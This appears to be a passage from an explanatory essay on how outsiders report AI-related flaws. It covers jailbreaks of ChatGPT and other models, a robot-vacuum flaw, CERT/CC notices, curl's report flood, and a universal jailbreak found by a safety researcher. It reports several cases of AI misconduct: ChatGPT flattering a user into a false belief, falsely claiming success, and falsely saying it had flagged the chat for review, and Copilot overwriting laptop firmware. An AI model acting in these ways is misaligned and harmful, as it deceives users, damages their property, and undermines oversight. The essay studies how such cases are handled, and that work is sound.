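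An amateur can easily copy the order in which the team worked. It first looked for people who could repair the flaw, and decided what to tell the public only after they had repaired it. It expanded the test from ricin to 72 harmful proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) only after the makers of the screening software had joined and could use the results to improve their products. An amateur can likewise leave further tests to the developer.

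An amateur can also use tiers, by writing a short description of the problem that would be safe for a stranger to read and keeping the full conversation for someone who has shown that they can fix it. For anything in between, it is useful to compare the material with what is already available, as the team did, though an amateur may need an expert's help to do this. Alexanian invited people dealing with this kind of material to talk to her or her colleagues, and a first message to them need contain only the short description.

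Amateurs would be wrong to copy one of the team's rules. Beal and his colleagues reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to it to be told. In 2023 only a small number of specialists met that test. With a public chatbot, nearly anyone can repeat a finding in minutes once they know what to ask, so the same rule would let an amateur tell almost everybody.

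The long delay need not discourage amateurs, because nearly all of it was spent deciding what to publish. Someone who reports a flaw privately and leaves the paper to others has done the part that took two weeks. They may get no credit, and the public may never learn of the flaw if the people who fixed it choose to say nothing.

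## Coordinated disclosure by outsiders: a robot vacuum, a laptop and ChatGPT

Microsoft's security staff recommended coordinated vulnerability disclosure to the toxin researchers. The procedure was routine in computer security, where many reports come from outsiders. In 2026 it more or less worked for two people who found flaws by accident, one in a robot vacuum and the other in a laptop. People who came upon flaws in chatbots have had a harder time with it.

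### From discovery to credit

Someone who finds a flaw first records enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the product, its version, the date and what they did. They stop testing once the flaw is clear and avoid opening other people's data. Then they report it to whoever can fix it, usually through a security email address or a web form. If nobody answers, or if the flaw affects several companies' products, they can take the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University.

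The company's staff then triage incoming reports, sorting them by whether they are real and how serious they are. They repeat the discoverer's steps on their own equipment. Many reports end there because the staff see nothing wrong, already know of the problem, or think it too minor. If they accept the report, engineers write a fix, test it, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product, and send out an update.

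The embargo runs while the engineers work on a fix. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts a company, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A longer embargo lets engineers be more careful, but it also gives criminals more time to find the same flaw. When the embargo ends, the company, the discoverer or the coordinator publishes an advisory so owners can find out whether their product has the flaw and how to get the fix. The advisory usually credits the discoverer by name, and some companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, through programmes called bug bounties.

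Coordinated disclosure relies on some conditions that software usually meets. The product has an identifiable owner who can change it, the company can reproduce the flaw and confirm that the fix removes it, and the fix reaches the product's users. If the maker of an old router has stopped issuing updates, an advisory mostly informs attackers, because the router's owners can do little except stop using it.

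### Seven thousand vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, thought it would be fun to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to build his own app. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that when he connected the app, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, because the servers accepted proof that he owned one vacuum as permission to access them all. He could look through their cameras, listen through their microphones and generate floor plans of the homes they were cleaning.

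Azdoufal used AI to help find a flaw in a household product, rather than a dangerous AI capability. He told The Verge that he was not a security professional. He emailed DJI, but by his account the company never answered the emails and sent him only robotic replies in private messages on X. Meanwhile, he was posting about his progress on X, and he took the story to The Verge.

On 10 February 2026 Azdoufal demonstrated the flaw to a reporter at The Verge, who at first suspected that the AI tool had made the robots up. A colleague of the reporter had just reviewed a Romo and supplied its serial number. Using that number from another country, Azdoufal correctly reported that the vacuum was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. A journalist with no security training could check these details against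 a real house, and few people who report an alarming chatbot reply can offer proof this good.

The demonstration also showed that DJI had not fully fixed the flaw. About half an hour earlier, a spokesperson had told The Verge that the company had resolved it the week before. Azdoufal's laptop then logged 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. DJI later explained that a first update, on 8 February, had not reached all its servers, and that it completed a second on 10 February. By the next morning Azdoufal could not reach any vacuums, including his own. Owners did not have to do anything because the fault was on DJI's side.

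DJI and Azdoufal disagree about who found the flaw first. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found it in a routine internal review in late January, and that two independent researchers then reported it through the bug bounty. Azdoufal does not believe that DJI found it alone. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) gives a third account, in which he shared the finding with The Verge and the reporter alerted DJI. A prompt, dated reply to his first email would at least have established when DJI heard from him. Acknowledging reports quickly is also in a company's own interest, because if it did find the flaw first, it can say so in the reply, before the claim looks like an excuse.

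Azdoufal admitted that he had not followed the rules, but thought that following them to the end would probably have left the flaw open for longer. "I just want this fixed," he said. The false assurance on 10 February partly supports him, because without the demonstration DJI might have gone on believing that its first update had worked. But DJI completed the second update that same day and may already have been working on it. Posting live also put thousands of strangers at risk, because anyone who followed the posts, owned a Romo and had a similar AI coding tool could have tried to repeat the work while the servers were still open. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, points out that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit these flaws.

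He was more careful with his access. He tested the live video on his own vacuum and with a friend. He also gave a limited, read-only version of his app to Gonzague Dambricourt, a technology executive in France, who used it to watch the camera on his own Romo. That was a useful independent check, though handing over a working tool is riskier than describing the flaw. The scanner collected more than 100,000 messages from other people's devices, far more than anyone needed to confirm the problem.

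Azdoufal said he had found other flaws that DJI had not fixed, and The Verge handled these more conventionally. It described one, which let owners see their own video without entering a PIN, but withheld another because it was so serious. In effect, the journalist imposed an embargo that Azdoufal had not arranged. DroneXL (2026) reported that the withheld flaw was still open on 17 February and that DJI had promised a fix within weeks.

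*DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (DroneDJ, 2026) reports that in March Azdoufal shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. The company confirmed that it had compensated a researcher but did not say who or for what. DJI had treated an earlier outsider, Kevin Finisterre, much worse, although he broke fewer disclosure customs than Azdoufal did. In 2017 Finisterre reported that DJI's developers had left the keys to customer data in public code. According to DroneXL, DJI also promised him a $30,000 bounty, sent him a contract that lawyers considered unsignable, and then threatened him under an American anti-hacking law.

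### A request to dim the screen

Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, asked Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to adjust the screen backlight on a Surface laptop. Claburn (2026), in *Microsoft has mostly repaired flaw in Surface hardware*, reports that Copilot wrote and ran four increasingly aggressive scripts as it searched for the right setting. The scripts overwrote the laptop's firmware, the built-in software that a computer needs to start. The laptop kept running until the next restart, then would not turn on again. Darcy said the damage was permanent and that repair could require a new motherboard costing hundreds of dollars.

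Darcy was a professional, but he had asked for a dimmer or brighter screen and was not looking for a flaw. Microsoft spent about 90 days quietly repairing the flaw before The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 12 June 2026. Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked* reproduces the company's statement, which thanks Darcy and The Register for reporting the issue "under a coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The private report, time for repairs, and then publication and credit were closer to the standard procedure than anything in the DJI case.

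The repair was harder to deliver than DJI's because it had to reach individual laptops. Microsoft had updates for "most" of the affected devices by June. Its source told The Register that the flaw seemed to be present in several generations of Surface Laptop and Surface Book, but only owners who had turned off certain built-in protections were at risk. People do that, for example, to install Linux or use custom drivers. Businesses that manage their employees' laptops centrally were not at risk.

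Microsoft also insisted that there was "no realistic attack scenario". An attacker would need full control of the machine, with its protections already off, and could then do almost any damage without this flaw. That is sound reasoning about attackers, but none was involved here. An AI assistant with too much freedom destroyed Darcy's laptop while trying to carry out his request, and the same could happen to another owner who asks for the same thing. Security triage focuses on what an intruder could do, so it can underrate harm that happens without one, though Microsoft made the repair in this case.

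### A prompt that nobody wanted

In 2024, Mark Pesce, an IT consultant who also writes for The Register, was using a language model to build a tool that would judge similarity for a legal client. One of his prompts made the model produce gibberish. He tried the prompt on other companies' models, and most of them did the same. The gibberish itself wasn't dangerous, but anyone with the prompt could disrupt services that relied on those models.

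Pesce then had trouble finding anyone to take the report. He published an article about the experience without revealing the prompt. One reader, replying in Stachelski's forum thread *An interesting article on the state of LLMs (and reporting bugs)*, concluded that the companies either did not care or had nobody who knew enough to see that the bug could be severe. A report may also have reached someone who understood it but never wrote back, and an outsider could not tell which of these explanations was true.

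In a follow-up that July, which survives as an extract in Vumetric's *Big Tech's eventual response to my LLM-crasher bug report was dire* (2024), Pesce wrote that the article had brought him many times more email than his previous ten years of writing. Too much of it, he said, came from people who wanted the prompt so that they could break chatbots themselves. A well-known figure in computer networking also asked for the prompt, promising to pass it to the right group at the large company where he now worked.

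Pesce had published only the fact that the prompt existed, and that was enough to attract people who wanted to misuse it, as Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard would predict. The article also attracted someone who might get the problem fixed. Both kinds of reader emailed to ask for the same thing, and a person working alone cannot reliably tell them apart. A coordinator has a reliable way to do so because it already has verified contacts at the companies and can send the details only to them.

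Some of the models that had crashed then stopped crashing. Pesce thought that ChatGPT and Copilot seemed to have been patched, but he could only infer this from their behaviour. He concluded that his discovery had exposed "an almost complete lack of bug reporting infrastructure". The companies had probably repaired the fault, which was in one sense a good outcome, but he could not tell what they had changed or whether they had tested for similar prompts. Because nobody announced the repair, other developers whose models had the same fault learned nothing from it.

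### David Kuszmar's search for someone to tell

In November 2024 David Kuszmar, an independent researcher, noticed while working on something else that ChatGPT could be led to give dangerous instructions that its safeguards should have blocked. He tried to tell OpenAI but could not reach anyone. By his account to the security news site BleepingComputer, OpenAI pointed him to the outside firm that ran its bug bounty, but he considered the material too sensitive to share with a third party. He also tried the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but neither helped.

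Kuszmar told BleepingComputer that he spent weeks in dread and physical pain, overwhelmed by the need to get somebody to look at the evidence. He believed that a product used by hundreds of millions of people would explain how to make weapons, and that he was one of very few who knew. Distress like this matters to everyone else because it pushes people to post the evidence publicly, where somebody will look at it. An acknowledgement from a person at OpenAI in the first week, even one that promised nothing, might have relieved much of the pressure.

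BleepingComputer's journalists also contacted OpenAI in December and got no reply. They then referred Kuszmar to CERT/CC, which reached the company after he and they had failed to. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#733789* (2025) records that the centre notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. Its staff reproduced the failure several times, so Kuszmar finally had independent confirmation. They published the note on 30 January 2025, 45 days after contacting the company, and thanked him by name.

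Kuszmar had already asked CISA, which sponsors the coordinator CERT/CC, but he still needed a journalist to direct him there. Someone who knows about CERT/CC can skip most of this search. Its reporting system is open to the public, and it can contact a company's security staff directly, which an outsider usually cannot.

CERT/CC's note reports that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability, and quotes a spokesperson who appreciated the disclosure and said the company was "constantly working" to make its models more robust. But the form at the end of the note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says CERT/CC had received no statement from the vendor. The quotation most likely reached CERT/CC by some route other than the official form, but the note still gives conflicting information about whether the flaw was fixed. BleepingComputer ran its own tests around the time of publication and found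 that the problem had not entirely disappeared.

Kuszmar kept looking, and reported another failure that affected many companies' chatbots. In July 2026 he told his story in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026) describes several systemic weaknesses that affected nearly all major language models. He calls for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research before society depends further on these systems. By then he was arguing about how companies should develop AI, which a security team could not resolve by handling a bug report. His experience is fair evidence for more transparency, but weaker evidence for slower deployment, because a company could answer reports promptly without delaying its releases.

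All four discoverers relied on journalists. The Verge got a statement from DJI when Azdoufal could get only robotic replies, The Register shared the credit for the Surface report, Pesce had his own column, and BleepingComputer knew about CERT/CC. Because these cases all became public, they leave out people who wrote to a company and got a quick, private answer, as well as people who never found a journalist. It is hard to guess which group is larger.

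### Whether a bad answer counts as a flaw

Security teams usually define a vulnerability as something that lets an intruder do what a system's owner has forbidden, such as reading other customers' data. Dangerous advice from a chatbot doesn't fit this definition, because the user receives text without breaking into anything. Laborde found that Anthropic kept reports of such advice out of its formal disclosure policy. OpenAI excluded them from its bug bounty at the time because it did not consider the problems discrete bugs that engineers could directly fix.

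This is partly reasonable, because people who triage software reports can tell whether a stranger can read a database, but not whether a chatbot's chemistry is correct. CERT/CC's staff, likewise, could confirm that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed, but would have needed other specialists to say whether the instructions it gave would work. But a report sent elsewhere often loses the dates, the acknowledgement and the deadline that make coordinated disclosure useful to outsiders.

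DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave the clearest example of the mismatch. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two further jailbreaks, one reported by Kuszmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. According to the notice (Cullen, 2025), CERT/CC notified DeepSeek on 6 March and the company replied on 27 March. After internal discussions, DeepSeek had decided that what looked like its model's private settings in the report was a hallucination, made up by the model. It therefore considered this a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

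DeepSeek's reply was reasonable about the settings, since chatbots do invent them and an outsider can easily mistake them for a leak. But the company also conceded that someone had got past the model's safeguards, which was the point of the notice. The notice still lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak. A reader who looked only at that status would think the model had resisted, when the company had just classified the failure differently.

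The report to the company apparently combined a real failure with a mistaken claim of a leak, and the company focused on the leak in its reply. Amateurs who report only what they are sure of give the people doing triage less to dismiss.

### What would count as fixed

After DJI's second update, Azdoufal ran his scanner again and no vacuums appeared. A fix to a chatbot is rarely this easy to confirm, because the chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and a single refusal may be luck. Companies also change their models without notice, as Pesce discovered, so someone who repeats the prompt a month later may be testing a different model.

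A model that reliably refuses a prompt may still answer the same request in different words. Engineers can make such failures rarer by training the model on more examples of what to refuse or adding filters that check the conversation. But they have no single faulty line of code to correct, so they can't rule out that another wording will work. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the offending message, stated that it broke the rules, and then answered it anyway, and it would be hard to say whether such a system was 50% fixed or not fixed at all.

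Partial fixes make the embargo harder to use. In software, the embargo can end once the update is out, because publishing the details then does limited harm. A chatbot company may truthfully report that it has mitigated a problem that a patient person could still revive from a published description, so its report is weak evidence that the details are safe to publish. A discoverer who wants the public to know can reveal much less by publishing a dated statement that a safeguard failed and that the company has responded.

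CERT/CC's own notices were less restrained. They follow the format of a software advisory and explain in general terms how each jailbreak worked. Administrators need that detail to protect their own computers, but ChatGPT users have nothing to install and no setting to change. The explanations could help developers test their models if CERT/CC had not already contacted them. But CERT/CC could also have sent those developers the explanations privately, which is part of a coordinator's job.

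### One flaw, eight companies

According to CERT/CC's April 2025 notice, the first of the two jailbreaks affected eight services, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. The second affected all but Meta's. Nearly identical wording worked on each service. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their reach across the industry raised the risk.

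Coordinators have long dealt with flaws that many companies share. In software, these flaws usually come from a common component, so its maintainer can write one fix for everyone. The eight companies shared no such component. Their models had similar weaknesses, probably because the companies train them in similar ways, and each company had to find its own fix. According to the notice, various companies had changed their services, but it does not specify what each one did.

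A shared flaw also complicates the embargo, because a company that publishes early exposes the others. CERT/CC's fixed deadline at least stops the slowest company from delaying publication forever. CERT/CC published the April notice 50 days after it notified DeepSeek, close to its usual 45 days. An amateur working alone would have had to find eight contacts, persuade each to reply, and get them all to agree on a date. This is the best reason to go to a coordinator early when the same prompt works on more than one company's chatbot. Checking every chatbot first, however, would produce more dangerous material than the report needs.

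### Models that nobody can recall

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is in one way easier to fix than a laptop, because the developer changes the system once and every user gets the change, as DJI's customers did. But DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral have also released the weights (the trained parameters) of some of their models, so anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can publish a better version, but this doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

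Old software also stays on people's computers, but most owners want the update because the flaw puts them at risk. A Surface owner who skips Microsoft's repair may lose a laptop. Coordinated disclosure assumes that users will cooperate once they hear about the fix, but the users who matter most here, those who want dangerous advice, will keep the model that gives it.

Reporting such a flaw privately is still worthwhile, because the developer can test for it before releasing the next model and warn others who are about to release theirs. But no embargo will make the prompt safe to publish while people still run the old copies.

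## False discoveries and the flood of reports

Some people who warn companies and governments about a dangerous discovery are mistaken, and their messages arrive in the same inboxes as accurate ones. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, warned several agencies that the world's encryption could be broken. His discovery was false. He and ChatGPT had built it up over about three weeks, during which he asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether it was real. To the people who received his messages, he would have looked much like David Kuszmar, whose unanswered report CERT/CC later confirmed.

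### Three weeks in May

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of an investigation by The New York Times, follows the conversation from its start on 6 May. Brooks had watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He said mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Together they developed a theory in which numbers change over time. When Brooks said he had not finished high school, the chatbot listed famous people without degrees.

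Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory on encryption. The programs made little progress, but the chatbot then falsely reported a success. Brooks did not have the training to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the newspaper, said it mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn banks and governments, which would have been exposed if the result had been real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the first warnings to 15 May. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts across North America. He also telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. ChatGPT drafted the messages and suggested that he describe himself on LinkedIn as an independent security researcher. Given what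 he believed, contacting people who could strengthen the defences was responsible.

Only one person replied, a mathematician at an American federal agency, who asked for proof. By Milton's account, the mathematician sent Brooks some puzzles to solve with the new theory and then stopped writing. ChatGPT told Brooks that the silence showed how serious his findings were, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He started looking through his curtains before he left the house.

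Brooks also asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, which first replied that such a theory would be the work of an almost unprecedented mind. He realised that his questions had been leading, so on 24 May he started a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that it had all been fiction. He later told Michigan Public (2026) that he had fully believed it.

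### What the transcript showed

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the whole exchange of more than a million words. He ran OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation of over 200 messages. According to Milton, 86% of ChatGPT's messages agreed with Brooks unwaveringly and 91% flattered him as unique. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler's conclusion that OpenAI could detect this behaviour but had not connected detection to anything that would interrupt the behaviour. OpenAI responded that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

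Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have made a report to OpenAI. Once Brooks understood what had happened, he told the chatbot to report itself so that other people would not go through the same thing. It replied that it had marked the conversation for human review. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, recounts that Brooks asked for evidence and got more false assurances. ChatGPT could not flag conversations for review, but it was so insistent that Adler checked with OpenAI, his former employer. Raising an alarm in a chat does not alert anyone, even if the chatbot says it does.

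Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. After several formulaic answers, he received a reply that seemed to come from a person and acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler judged most of the responses generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalisation settings, and support staff did not pass the case to the team responsible for safety. Unlike the false alarm Brooks had sent to the agencies that month, this report was true. He had found a serious safeguard failure by accident and could document it at length, but the company handled his report little better than the agencies had handled the earlier one. He sued OpenAI that November, and by January 2026 he was overseeing a support group of more than 200 people affected by similar conversations.

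### Why the chatbot was a poor judge

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The study included only people who reported harm, so it cannot show how common such conversations are.

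*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot can mislead a simulated user who reasons perfectly. In each round, the user states which of two hypotheses she favours, the chatbot mentions one piece of evidence, and she revises her belief exactly as probability theory requires. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary.

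Each piece of evidence is weak, only 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, but the effects multiply. If a trusting user starts out 50% confident in each hypothesis and hears *n* more items for the false one than for the true one, her odds in favour of the false one become 1.5^*n* to 1. When *n* is 12, the odds are about 130 to 1, so she is more than 99% certain of something untrue.

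Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user almost never became 99% certain of the false hypothesis with an impartial chatbot, but did in half the conversations with one that always flattered her. Flattery in only a tenth of the replies raised the rate measurably. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might flatter her also helped only partly. Brooks suspected this of ChatGPT, and at one point called it a "hype man".

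The simulated user is worse off than a real one because she hears only from the chatbot. But Brooks's requests for a reality check failed for the same reason. He kept asking the same source the same question, in a conversation that already contained its earlier answers, so 50 reassurances gave him little more evidence than one.

### Checks that work

The first useful check is to try a new session without the conversation history. When The New York Times gave excerpts of Brooks's conversation to two other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked them to continue, both went along with the discovery much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had earlier helped Brooks because it received the whole story in a single message. A new chat may still be influenced by the history, since ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations unless the user turns its memory off.

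Asking a different model also helps if the question is neutral. Brooks's first attempt with Gemini, another company's model, failed because he asked in a way that invited praise. Describing the claim as somebody else's and asking for the most likely reasons it is wrong is better. The answer is still only a first opinion, because Gemini was responding to a summary and would probably have been just as discouraging to the rare person who had found something real.

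The third check is to ask an expert to refute the claim. Brooks showed screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic, but none of them could have spotted the error. The federal mathematician's puzzles were a much better test. If Brooks could not use the theory to solve a puzzle whose answer the mathematician already knew, the claim was false. If he could, he would have had strong evidence to show any cryptographer without explaining his method.

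Last, the discoverer can compare the finding with what is already public, since a theory that seems new may already exist under another name. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a post on LessWrong, recommends such checks even to people who feel confident, because far more people have wrongly believed they made a breakthrough than have actually made one.

None of these checks requires repeating the request that produced the dangerous reply or pasting that reply into another chatbot.

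### Rejection by rule

LessWrong's moderators see many such claims. Their rules exclude posts that rely heavily on AI-written text, as well as basic case studies of conversations with chatbots. In the rejection notice, the moderators say that these posts are nearly always alike and that their authors are usually wrong about how new or interesting the material is. They add that they "haven't necessarily reviewed your case in detail" because they receive several a day.

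That notice appears above a post by Ahmed Amer, who describes more than two years of professional work testing AI safeguards. Amer reported a method that defeated many companies' models but withheld it as an information hazard. Amer admits that this sounds like "trust me, I found something big but can't tell you what" and that readers would be right to be sceptical. Amer may have found something serious, but a moderator with a few minutes to review the post could not have known.

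Many reports are weak because they depend on what a chatbot says about itself. In *Serious LLM Misbehavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described a model that said it had broken its rules, threatened its creator and claimed access to restricted data. The user had started a formal report, withdrawn it over legal doubts, and asked for help handling the matter responsibly. The forum closed the thread automatically after 21 hours. Chatbots readily make such statements, as Brooks's did when it described reports it had never sent, so a transcript proves only that the model produced the words. A two-line explanation of this would have helped the user more than closing the thread did.

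### The curl project

Software maintainers have better figures on false reports. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that is installed on billions of devices. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports, and that only about 5% had identified real vulnerabilities.

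The team tried several ways to deter invented reports. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg added a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards to remove the incentive for inventing reports.

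The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, a month after leaving the reporting platform, but still offered no rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By April, worthless reports had stopped being a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood.

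Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the people who sent junk, but it does not explain why the remaining reports became so good. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are the more likely cause. A rule against reports written with AI would have saved curl's team a lot of time in 2025, but a year later it would have rejected almost every report of a real vulnerability.

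The curl team now receives too many valid reports. In July 2026 it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to let its members rest. Since late October it has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where others can help assess them. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps a private channel on HackerOne for more serious ones. In November an automated service run by Anthropic sent 45 reports at once, of which the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and treated 36 as ordinary bugs.

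### One thousand reports

When few reports are real, even a good filter can pass mostly false ones. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of dangerous capabilities, of which 10 are real, and its filter passes 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones. Experts would then receive 9 real reports and about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only about 15% of the reports they review would be real. The filter would also reject one real report.

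The result depends heavily on what share of the reports were real before filtering. The second column below applies the same filter to reports of which 5% are real, the share curl reported in mid-2025.

| | 10 real in 1,000 | 50 real in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports that pass | 9 | 45 |
| False reports that pass | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of passing reports that are real | 15% | 49% |
| Real reports lost | 1 | 5 |

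For an overloaded team, a filter that sometimes discards a real report is still much better than a backlog, even when the subject is a weapon and losing any real report may seem unacceptable. If the team's experts have time for only 100 of the 1,000 reports and choose at random, they will find one of the 10 real ones on average. With the filter, they can read everything that passes and find nine.

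A false alarm takes up perhaps an hour of an expert's time, while ignoring a true report could leave a dangerous capability open to the public for months. If each report takes an hour to read, the filter saves about 940 hours for the one real report it loses. That tradeoff is reasonable for minor bugs. But when a report could involve help with a biological weapon, a company that can spare the 940 hours should probably use them to read the reports the filter would reject.

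Companies will also find it hard to identify the real discoveries they have missed. In the first example, the lost report is one of about 940 rejected ones, so a spot check of 50 would find it only about 5% of the time. Letting people appeal is more efficient, because they know which reports are theirs and have a reason to come back. But people with false discoveries come back too, sometimes more insistently. Companies therefore have to ask people who appeal for something they could not provide if their discovery were false, as the mathematician did when he sent Brooks the puzzles.

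A short reply explaining why a report was rejected would help even people whose claims are wrong. Brooks wanted someone qualified to tell him whether his work was any good, but for nine days after his first warnings almost no one replied, which left ChatGPT to supply the explanation. With almost no effort, recipients could send a standard message saying that most such claims turn out to be false, suggesting neutral questions in a fresh session, and stating what evidence would get a second look.

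### What to put in the first message

Stenberg, who has handled more than a thousand reports, has published advice on writing good ones. *What Makes a Vulnerability Report Excellent*, by the disclosure group disclose.io, summarizes his main points. He wants a report to open with a few sentences on what is wrong and why it matters, and to include the usual details for reproducing the problem. He also wants the sender to stay available for questions. The group adds that AI can now make any report look professional, so a report's value depends on whether a competent person has reproduced the problem and vouches for the report.

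Most of this also suits reports of a dangerous AI capability, but the steps for reproducing the capability may themselves be dangerous. The sender can leave them out of the first message, as the toxin researchers' tiers allowed, and offer them to a named member of the safety team. The sender can still name the model and the type of harm, list the checks made so far, say who with relevant knowledge, if anyone, has looked at the claim, and admit what is still uncertain. This gives the recipient a better basis for judging the claim than Amer's readers had, because someone who can test the evidence can ask for it.

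The sender should write the message personally. ChatGPT drafted Brooks's warnings, and people who read many reports may recognise a chatbot's style and stop reading. A plain account from someone who says they are a recruiter is also more believable than one from someone who started calling themselves a security researcher a week earlier. The sender can leave out theories about why the model behaved as it did, or whether it is conscious, unless somebody asks.

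## A research prompt that turned out to defeat the safeguards of many models

Companies that receive many false alarms look for signs that a report is real, and Rich Barton-Cooper could offer most of those signs. In August 2025 he was building tools at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, to detect AI agents that secretly misbehave. He planned to publish the code for other researchers to use. On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse one of the prompts in the code. He tried the prompt that afternoon, and after two or three hours of minor changes he had a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request.

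The discovery was only partly an accident. Barton-Cooper did not set out to write a jailbreak, but he found this one because he stopped to ask how his work could do harm. He then spent about three days testing it on other leading models, and it worked on three of the four he tried.

Barton-Cooper was a safety researcher who knew how to measure a jailbreak's success. He also got a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to review some of the replies. The biologist judged that they were sometimes incomplete or wrong but gave extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects. Few amateurs could arrange such a review, so they would probably have even more trouble than he did getting a company's attention.

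When he later tested 23 models from seven providers, the jailbreak succeeded 84–100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable and never on Anthropic's recent models. Another AI model graded the replies on how specific and convincing they were, so the grades don't measure whether the instructions would work. The biologist's opinion is therefore important evidence that the danger was real, though it covered only a small part of the results.

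### Where the reports could go

Barton-Cooper started contacting the affected companies that September. Most of them had programmes that paid outsiders for reports of flaws, but few of these accepted jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had reported two months earlier in *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) that Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and Meta's was limited to privacy and security.

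In October, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok. The company's bug bounty does not cover jailbreaks, and its instructions direct researchers to a separate email address for its safety team, which he used. He attached screenshots of several dangerous replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that he received only an automated response.

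On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI invites people to report safety problems and promises, "We take every report seriously." Someone at the company may have read the message and acted on it, but the sender had no way to know. People who report ordinary security flaws covered by xAI's bounty usually get an initial assessment within about a day and a resolution within about three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

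Google clarified its position that same month, when it launched a new reward programme for flaws in its AI products. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report dangerous content through the feedback buttons inside each product. They explained that these buttons record details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version.

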